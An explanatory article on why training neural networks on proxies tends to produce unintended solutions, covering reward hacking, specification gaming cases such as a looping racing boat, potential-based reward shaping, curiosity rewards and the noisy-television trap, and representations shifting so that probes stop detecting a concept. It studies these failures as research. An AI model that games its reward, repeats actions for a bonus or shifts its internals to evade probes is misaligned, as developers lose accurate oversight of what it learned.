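# Why training a neural network directly for a named internal behaviour tends to produce something else

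## What it means to train a network for an internal behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers almost always set the weights by training rather than by hand. They choose a measure of how well the network performs, then run a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve that measure. The measure usually depends only on the network's outputs, for example whether it labelled an image correctly or wrote code that passed its tests.

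Sometimes a developer also cares how the network arrives at its outputs. An employer might want a program that scores job applications without relying on the applicant's gender. A researcher might want a game-playing agent that explores out of curiosity, or a language model whose individual neurons a person can interpret. Such an inner property is called a target behaviour. Training needs a number to improve, and nobody has a direct measure of a property like curiosity, so the developer has to pick something measurable to stand for it, called the proxy. Training can often change the weights in a way that improves the proxy without producing the target behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

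### How training changes the weights

In the simplest kind of training, the developer has a set of examples with known answers. A loss function turns the network's errors on those examples into a single number, and lower is better. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the loss to the height of a landscape in which each weight is a coordinate. Someone looking for the lowest point in the dark can put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The gradient is the list of slopes at the ball's current position, one for each weight, and a step of gradient descent moves every weight slightly downhill:

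θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is one weight, J is the loss, and ε, the learning rate, sets the step size. The procedure ends when the slopes are almost zero, which may happen at a local minimum rather than the global one.

This rule does not depend on why a change lowers the loss. Hanada gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier whose training pictures include several Siberian huskies against snow. Weights that treat snow as a sign of a dog classify those pictures correctly, so the loss landscape may have a dip at those weights.

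For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers use reinforcement learning. The network, called the policy in this setting, produces a move or a piece of text, partly at random, and a scorer assigns it a number called the reward. The scorer may be a game, a set of unit tests or a second network trained on human ratings. Policy gradient, a widely used method, calculates the change in weights that would make each response more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. Implementations usually subtract an average from the reward first, so high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward therefore affects the weights only as a multiplier, and only through responses the network has actually produced.

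### Activations, representations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A representation is the way activations encode information. For example, if harmful requests produce activations that lie further along some direction, on average, than those produced by harmless requests, that direction encodes harmfulness.

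A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs, labels each one for the presence of the concept, runs the network on them, and records the activations z at one layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the labels from z alone. The most common kind of probe computes a weighted sum, v·z + c, and a high value means that the concept is probably present. The vector v gives the concept's direction in activation space.

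*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe detects correlations in the activations, and these need not be the variables that cause the output. This limitation affects any method built on probes. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into two kinds of training goal: expression, which concerns whether a concept appears in the activations or outputs, and reliance, which concerns whether the network's decision depends on it. For example, a probe might detect an applicant's gender in the activations of a résumé screener whose scores would stay the same if only the gender changed. That screener expresses gender internally but does not rely on it. It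 is just as common for a model to need to rely on a concept that it should not express in its output. To refuse a harmful request, a language model has to rely on recognising the harm, but it should not produce harmful text.

### Proxies and alternative solutions

Training on a proxy can go wrong even when the goal lies entirely in the outside world. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and stacking it is fairly hard, and the agent instead flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face.

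This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective in a way its designer did not intend. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a stricter definition for a single training update. Let R be the reward used in training, R* the intended reward, and J a policy's expected total reward. An update from policy π to policy π′ induces reward hacking if it raises the expected training reward but lowers the expected intended reward, that is, if J_R(π′) > J_R(π) while J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π). Theorists have also studied which pairs of rewards make this possible.

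*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression. A reward reduces many considerations to one number, so behaviours that differ in ways people care about can receive the same score. In the paper's example, a flawed grader gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, stronger optimisation makes the score a worse guide to quality, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

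The stricter definition requires that something get worse. A broader term is useful for internal behaviours, because training for them often changes nothing relevant. We call any change that improves the proxy without producing the target behaviour an alternative solution, whether or not it does harm.

Alternative solutions are also harder to notice inside a network. Anyone watching the robot arm can see a flipped block, but two networks with the same outputs may work quite differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained on the finished image by ordinary gradient descent. Because the only inputs are coordinates, each hidden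 neuron's activity can be displayed as an image, which shows how the network builds up the skull. The evolved network largely kept separate features of the picture separate, while the network trained by gradient descent split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled those pieces together. Any score computed from the finished picture would be the same for both, so a developer who wants the first kind of network has to measure something inside it.

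### The general objective and what it leaves open

The direct way to act on such a measurement is to add it to the loss. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the total is

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · ω(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, R is now the task loss, and ω is a number, zero or greater, that measures how badly the network violates the developer's requirement according to the proxy. The factor λ sets how much the violation counts against the task. (A developer who rewards a proxy instead of penalising its opposite only flips a sign.) A finite λ does not guarantee that the violation reaches zero. It sets a price.

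Such a term can have an effect without damaging performance because the task alone does not fully determine how the network works. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying details as arbitrary as the random seed. Performance on ordinary test data stayed level, but the networks performed differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose how a network reaches its answers. A pipeline that selects only for ordinary test performance picks arbitrarily among such networks, even when one of them works in the right way.

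The penalty λω ranks these equally good networks only by their values of ω. If one network has the target behaviour and another has an alternative solution with a lower ω, the second has the lower objective. Gradient descent moves in small steps from the current weights, so it may also settle on a nearby solution rather than a better one that lies behind a rise in the loss.

### An example with two weights

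The smallest network that shows the effect multiplies a number x by a weight a to get a hidden value, then multiplies the hidden value by a second weight b, so its output is y = b·a·x. Its task is to reproduce the input. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the squared-error task loss is R = ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1.

Suppose a developer wants the output to depend less on x, and takes the size of the hidden value as a sign of that dependence. The penalty is the average square of a·x, which makes ω = a². The true amount of dependence is the product ab, because that is how far the output moves when x moves by one unit. Starting from a = b = 1, here are two ways of cutting the penalty a hundredfold:

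| Weights | Dependence on x (ab) | Task loss R | Penalty ω | Total for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.01 | 0.406 |
| a = 0.1, b = 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The second row is what the developer intended, but it scores worse on the objective than doing nothing. The third row has by far the lowest total, and it leaves every output unchanged.

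Gradient descent moves towards the third row by itself. At the start the task loss is flat, so the first step comes entirely from the penalty and shrinks a. The output is now slightly too small, which gives the task loss a slope that raises b and slightly opposes the decrease in a. This process repeats, and with small enough steps a never stops shrinking and b never stops growing, though both change more and more slowly as the total loss approaches zero.

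A small change to the proxy reverses the outcome. If the penalty is a² + b², the pair a = 0.1, b = 10 has a penalty of 100.01, compared with 2 at the start, so rescaling no longer helps. For λ below one half, the total is now lowest where a and b are equal and ab = 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1, the dependence on x does fall, to 0.8, with a task loss of 0.02. Both versions have the form R + λω and penalise something inside the network, but only the first allows training to lower the penalty without raising the task loss.

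In larger networks, the hidden values can change in many more ways without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks of the form y = W₂W₁x, where x is a list of numbers and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes the hidden values and preserves every output. (In the two-weight network, Q is 0.1.) Something similar is possible in networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations, laid out together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The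 network's predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

A penalty can change a network's internal values without changing what the network computes. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, deliberately built a penalty that does this, acting only on the redundant scales of the neurons, to make training more stable. A developer who penalises activations to change a behaviour may accidentally do the same and leave the behaviour unchanged.

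Probes have the same problem. In a linear network, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder, which reads the hidden layer much as a probe does, and then let the weights drift among settings that compute the same function. The decoder's accuracy quickly fell, although the network's behaviour had not changed. They also found a general version of the a² + b² repair. When the hidden values and the outgoing weights are jointly as small as the task permits, the representation of the training data is fixed except for rotations and reflections. Their analysis covers which solutions exist, but not which ones training would reach. Gradient descent is biased towards some solutions, often those with small weights, so it may not reach a given alternative.

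The claim to test is that direct training on a proxy for an internal behaviour tends to produce something else when an alternative solution is easier to learn than the target behaviour and gradient descent can find it. Direct training can also succeed. Fel and colleagues substantially reduced several unwanted behaviours in models of up to 32 billion parameters by training on internal measurements, and the models kept their performance on the task. In some of the same experiments, the representation shifted so that the original probe no longer detected the concept correctly. They call this circumvention because the word implies no intent to hide anything. Telling these outcomes apart requires a held-out measure of the target behaviour, one that is not used in training.

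Direct optimisation adds a reward or penalty on the proxy. Incentive shaping instead changes the task, data, prompt or environment so that the target behaviour becomes the easiest way to do well. For example, researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic added an instruction to cheat to the training prompts, which reduced what models learned from code that cheats its tests. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a reason to look for such methods, because if the data teach a concept and the developer only blocks one direction that encodes it, the model eventually expresses the concept in another way.

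## Rewarding steps towards a goal

An agent rewarded only for finishing a task learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Developers have long dealt with this by adding smaller rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. Despite the similar name, it is usually closer to direct optimisation than to incentive shaping, with progress as the proxy for finishing the task. The early cases concern outward behaviour, so the failures were easy to see, and the mathematics is simple enough to work through exactly.

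### The bicycle and the boat

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At each moment the agent received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars, and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. After an average of about 500 falls, the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

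That reward worked for balancing because a beginner falls constantly and so gets frequent feedback. It would not have worked for riding to a particular place a kilometre away, which a wobbling agent would almost never reach by accident. For this problem, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, borrowed the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology. They first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent was rewarded for the half or so of each lap it spent heading towards the goal and was not punished for the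 rest. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

The best-known later case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

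The learning algorithm worked correctly in that case, because staying in the lagoon was the better strategy by the only measure it had. Krakovna and colleagues list the boat, like the bicycle, as a failure of reward shaping, since the targets reward steps on the way to the finish. Randløv and Alstrøm could remove the extra reward they had added, but OpenAI could not remove the points for targets without removing the whole score it trained on.

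### Why going in circles pays

Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal worth 10. It gets +1 for each step closer and nothing for a step back, and the episode ends at the goal. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8

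and stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth

1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The goal would have to be worth about 49 before finishing earned the agent more reward than looping. The result also depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.9, the endless loop is worth only about 5 and the goal about 11, so an agent trained with that discount should walk to the goal. A developer who tested the reward on that agent would see no problem with it.

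In other tasks, a much smaller mistake is enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a task with three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a goal worth M, and returns to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the developer instead assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's value, because every successful round passes through it. The agent can then stay there and collect 5 per step, while completing rounds earns only 105/102, or about 1.03 per step. Staying there earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this task.

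Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a task vulnerable in this way. The agent cannot return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some other state that leads towards them but is worth little in itself. CoastRunners has both, since a boat finishes a race once but the targets reappear. Their theorem covers only the three-state task, and they leave a general version to future work.

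They also argue that the same mistake arises when nobody writes the step reward by hand. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and people choose partly according to what they expect to happen next. A standard learning method that ignores this treats promising situations as rewarding in themselves. In one experiment they cite, an agent trained on such a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

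### Rewards that cancel on a round trip

One fix is to reward each step only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) did this with an agent that moved between street panoramas towards a destination. The agent could earn early rewards within 200 metres of the goal, but only once at each panorama and only while it was getting closer. This was meant to stop it from harvesting rewards around the goal. A longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one, and the reported performance counted only the reward for arriving. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a one-time bonus for a milestone prevents repeated collection but can still change which route an agent prefers.

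Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a hill. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Climbing earns a reward and descending incurs a charge. If γ = 1, any route that returns to its starting point has gained nothing.

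The discounted version works because the sum telescopes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for a path that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], which contains −γΦ(s₁) and so cancels the first term of the step before. Every intermediate potential disappears in the same way, leaving

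total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In the three-step example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, which is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The three steps forward now earn 1.02, 1.01 and 1, and their discounted sum is 1.02 + 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.99² × 1 = 3. An agent that steps back and forth earns 1.02 for going forward and loses 0.97 for going back. If it does this for ever, its discounted total is also 3, because γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Every path that reaches the goal or goes on for ever earns the same total of 3.

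| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 |
| +1 for each step closer | 12.8 | 50.3 |
| Potential-based, Φ = −distance | 12.8 | 3 |

The potential leaves the advantage of finishing at 9.8, the same as with no extra reward. But the agent now earns a reward on its first step in the right direction, so it can start learning before it has ever reached the goal.

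A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the exact amount, which would make learning easy. In the three-state task of Marklund and colleagues, giving that same amount as a reward on every visit produces the worst possible policy. The developer's knowledge of which states are promising is equally good in both cases, but rewarding the agent for being in a promising state does harm, while rewarding it for the change in promise from one state to the next helps.

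### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves alone

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward to such a process leaves its best policies unchanged. Klassen sets out the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Adding the extra reward changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the actions keep their ranking. Φ(s) is also subtracted from the value of every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays just as close to optimal.

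The version in Klassen's slides assumes a finite number of states and either a discount γ below 1 or a task in which every policy eventually reaches a final state, where the potential is set to zero. Grześ shows why the final potential matters even with discounting. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and an ending worth 100 with a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0, shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops restores the guarantee, including when the developer cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps, which is very common in practice.

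Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. Developers often do. *CycleRL* (2026), on a bicycle controller, gives the agent a constant reward for staying upright but weights the rewards for speed and heading more heavily, because otherwise the agent might learn to stand still. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives more reward per step for standing in the final zone than the robot can get per step while driving, so arriving earlier in a fixed-length episode yields a higher total. These rewards come with no general guarantee, but their designers could compare how much reward each behaviour would receive.

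The theorem is about the best policy, and training may stop well short of it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding the potential-based reward produces the same updates as starting the learner with different initial estimates of Q. A poor potential can therefore start the learner with poor estimates.

Adding a potential does not fix a flawed reward. If OpenAI had added one to the CoastRunners score, staying in the lagoon would still have been the best strategy. OpenAI would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing, and could then have used progress around the course as a potential. It suggested other remedies, such as learning from human demonstrations or adding human feedback on the agent's play.

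The main limitation of potential-based rewards for training internal behaviours is that they cannot favour a behaviour the task does not already favour. They add the same amount to every policy's total reward from a given starting state. If two policies do equally well at the task and only one has the target behaviour, they remain tied. If the behaviour reduces task performance, the policy without it still scores higher. A developer who wants a behaviour that the task does not favour has to use a reward that can change which policy is best. Bonuses for exploration or longer reasoning are attempts to do this.

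### Progress and messages in language-model training

On long tasks, language-model agents can fail too often to learn from reward, as in the bicycle example. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trains models on computing tasks such as rebuilding a damaged database. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that runs the model several times on the same task and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and failures score zero, no attempt is above average, so the model learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts per group and a 5 percent chance of success on each, this happens in 66 percent of groups. With a 1 percent chance, it happens in 92 percent.

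They construct each task from a known correct solution, so a program can score the agent's files against it after every turn. This score is the potential Φ, between 0 and 1, and each turn earns the change in Φ multiplied by 0.25. An agent that breaks something and mends it again gains nothing. However, Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, which gives a total reward of

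1 if the task is passed, otherwise 0, plus 0.25 × Φ(final state)

This changes the objective by rewarding partial work. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no single failure can beat a success. But over many attempts, a policy that never succeeds can still average more than one that sometimes does. A policy that always fails with four fifths of the work done averages 0.2, while one that succeeds a tenth of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125. To make the score hard to exploit, they also admit a task only if 14 deliberate attempts to game its progress score all earn zero.

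The resulting 27-billion-parameter model solved 28 percent of a set of computing and mathematics tasks within five tries, 65 percent better than the model it started from and level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. That gain includes the effect of the new training tasks as well as the reward. Still, it is good evidence that rewarding progress can work at scale when progress is measured exactly and the agent cannot earn reward for the same progress twice.

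Adding up step scores is riskier when the scores do not cancel out. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that this is a main cause of reward hacking when a second model grades each step of a language model's reasoning. Valuing a sequence by its lowest future reward instead of the sum substantially reduced the problem, presumably because adding steps that score well no longer raises the sequence's value. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length and shows that rewarding particular patterns of action can change which policy is best. Its experiments reward only the quality of the final result.

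In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what happened when they rewarded a particular action. They trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained, lost 1 for each it lost, and earned a further 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases, when players negotiate and give orders, and lost 0.05 for each message it sent in other phases.

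The model earned a bonus for each message it sent, and fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a centre. The bonus did not depend on a message's content, so sending the same text twice earned twice the bonus. Late in training, the model increasingly sent duplicate messages. Yan and colleagues found this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran the game transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3, and looked for features whose activity changed over training.

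While reading the transcripts, they noticed that the model had also started writing duplicate entries in the diary where it kept notes for itself, although diary entries were not rewarded. A text search confirmed that both kinds of duplication had increased.

GRPO gave each game a single score and made everything the model wrote in an above-average game more likely, including its diary, so repeated entries could have been reinforced just by appearing in the same games as repeated messages. The weight changes that made the model repeat messages may also have made it more repetitive in general. The study does not separate these explanations, and it has no run without the message bonus, so the duplication might have appeared anyway. Yan and colleagues analysed 6,400 games, but these came from only two training runs of 25 updates each, and the study shows the duplication in only one of them.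 That was the successful run, in which the total reward kept improving, so the habit did not stop the model from learning the game.

To make the message bonus potential-based, let Φ be 0.02 times the number of messages sent so far, set to zero when the game ends, and take γ = 1. The model still receives 0.02 for each message, but the last step of the game subtracts the whole amount. Sending duplicates would no longer increase the total reward. Neither would negotiating beyond what helps to win centres, though the bonus was presumably meant to encourage that extra negotiation.

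## Rewarding curiosity

Unlike a potential-based reward, an exploration bonus can change which policy is best. The most studied exploration bonus is meant to make the agent curious, so that it seeks out things it can learn from. The usual proxy for this behaviour is surprise, so the agent earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what happens next. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces this reward to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

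### How surprise becomes a reward

The agent needs a second network, a forward model, which learns to predict the result of each action. Suppose the agent sees xₜ and takes action aₜ. A network φ condenses each observation into a short list of features, and the forward model f predicts the features of the next observation. The agent then sees what actually happens, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

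reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The forward model trains on the same step, so its error there is usually smaller the next time. The agent gradually stops earning a reward in familiar places and has to go somewhere new to earn more.

An agent can receive this reward at every step, even in a game that gives points only at the end. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested it in a nine-room maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching it. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents that also received the surprise reward usually learned to reach it every time.

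Burda and colleagues also trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments and used the game score only for evaluation. With one choice of features, the agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. Dying sends the player back to the opening scene, which the forward model already predicts well, so agents learned to avoid dying without any penalty for it. The researchers suspect the agents scored well partly because game designers tend to put new sights along the route to a higher score. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

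Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, had a similar success in a simulated playroom. Their agent first learned to predict how its own movements changed its view. Once that became easy, most of the remaining surprise came from objects, and the agent began to seek them out and gather them. These 2018 results are now dated, but the weakness that the same researchers found in the reward has persisted.

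### The noisy television

A forward model can make errors because it has had too little experience or because the outcome is random. More experience reduces only the first kind of error, but the reward does not distinguish between them.

Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, and a corridor gives an error of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each visit after that. The total reward from the corridor can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Now suppose the agent can also flip a fair coin that shows 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is ½, which gives a squared error of ¼ on every flip. By the fourth visit, the corridor gives less reward per step than the coin, and eight flips give as much reward as the corridor ever could. An agent that maximises this reward should eventually keep flipping the coin.

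The usual version of this thought experiment replaces the coin with a television showing static. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they created it by adding a television to the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent still earned a point for reaching the goal. They trained agents with and without the television, using two kinds of features. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

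The experiment covers one maze that its designers built to show the effect. Two months later, though, a largely overlapping team found the same behaviour in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a surprise reward on a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the random repeats made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent through, so the prediction error there never went away. The agent scored 400 points on average, against 2,497 for an agent with no exploration reward.

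Unpredictability does not require randomness. Haber and colleagues describe a model that infers which action an agent took from what the agent saw before and after. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard the agent pushes, so the model cannot recover the force. An agent rewarded for that model's errors could earn reward by pushing things into the floor. Errors caused by a weak model can also add to the reward. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), on curious robots, keeps the vision model's flaws out of the reward by comparing the predicted image with that model's reconstruction of the next frame instead of the raw frame.

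### Changing what the agent has to predict

An early fix changed the proxy from surprise about everything to surprise about things connected with the agent's actions. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) trained the feature network φ to help identify which action the agent had taken between two observations. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push φ to encode them, and the forward model never has to predict them.

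They tested this by covering 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise. Their agent still reached the goal in every run, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had managed the same task without the noise. But the agent could not control that noise, as it could in the television experiment, where these features were one of the two kinds that failed. To show that the agent has changed the channel, the features have to record something about the new picture, which the forward model cannot predict. The features may also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

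Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues proposed in the second 2018 paper, removes the forward model. It passes the current observation through a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict the output. The second network's error is the reward. The random network always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is no randomness in what the second network has to predict. Errors remain high mainly for observations unlike those the agent has seen, so the proxy becomes novelty instead of surprise. On Montezuma's Revenge this agent averaged 8,152 points, a record at the time and above the human average of 4,753.

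Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Static also remains a problem, because every frame of it is a new image. The reward falls only when the second network has learned to handle static in general.

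### Rewarding progress instead of error

A third repair, from another of Schmidhuber's 1991 proposals, is to reward improvement in the forward model's predictions. In the example above, the agent now earns a total of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 for the corridor, and nothing for the coin once the model predicts ½. Much as with potential-based rewards, the improvements for any one transition add up to the difference between the first error and the last, so their total cannot exceed the first error.

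In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure this progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure it with one extra network, which learns to predict how large the forward model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that predicted error minus the logarithm of the current error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They also prove that comparing the current model with a single earlier one, instead of using the predicted error, can give a negative reward for informative data.

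The comparison of the proxies used a simulated car in a valley. The car's possible positions and speeds were divided into 100 cells, and the measure was how many cells the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation, so the agent could trigger the noise itself.

| Reward | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in action-related features | 91% | 13% |
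| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91% | 61% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The features that had resisted uncontrollable noise did worst when the agent controlled the noise. Learning progress held up best, but it explored less than two of the other methods when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues used only five runs, and the results varied a lot.

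Progress is a closer proxy for learning than error is, but it does not distinguish useful knowledge from trivia. A long recorded film playing on a television would give the model something to learn for as long as the film lasted. *Curiosity-Critic* points out that the reward also measures progress only on the current transition, so a model could earn it by improving there while its predictions got worse everywhere else. The paper proposes rewarding improvement over all the transitions the agent has visited.

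### Novelty rewards for language models

When a language model writes an answer, all the randomness comes from its own choices rather than from an outside source such as a television. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains that the next state is the text so far plus the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model chose. The model can therefore produce unpredictable text very easily, and the survey warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently.

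Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) used the simplest such score in *CDE*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and added a bonus for answers that the model gave a low probability per token. They expected the bonus to encourage improbable, low-quality answers, so they capped it at a fraction of the reward for correctness and reduced it during training. Average accuracy rose from 48.2 to 50.6 percent when the bonus stayed high and then dropped sharply, but stayed at 48.2 percent when the bonus never decreased.

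Every version capped the bonus, so the experiment does not show what an unlimited bonus would do, and Dai and colleagues do not report that the model wrote gibberish. It is unclear how much of the gain came from exploration, because the bonus also discourages confident mistakes. Among wrong answers, it is smallest for those the model was most confident in. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and the bonus prevented this.

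*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan et al., 2025) reports a clearer failure from applying random network distillation to reasoning. Scoring the text after every token severely degraded performance. Part of the reason is that short partial texts outnumber long ones, since only long answers produce long partial texts. In the paper's example, five answers of 253 to 701 tokens produce 2,434 partial texts, and more than half of those are no longer than the shortest answer. The predicting network gets little training on long texts, so they continue to look novel and the reward favours longer answers.

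Their repaired version scores each complete answer once and gives the bonus only to wrong answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 67.1 to 71.3 percent on an arithmetic puzzle. On school mathematics problems it improved from 80.8 to 82.5 percent, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. Its answers still became longer than in ordinary training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to more complex reasoning, but a remaining preference for length could also explain it.

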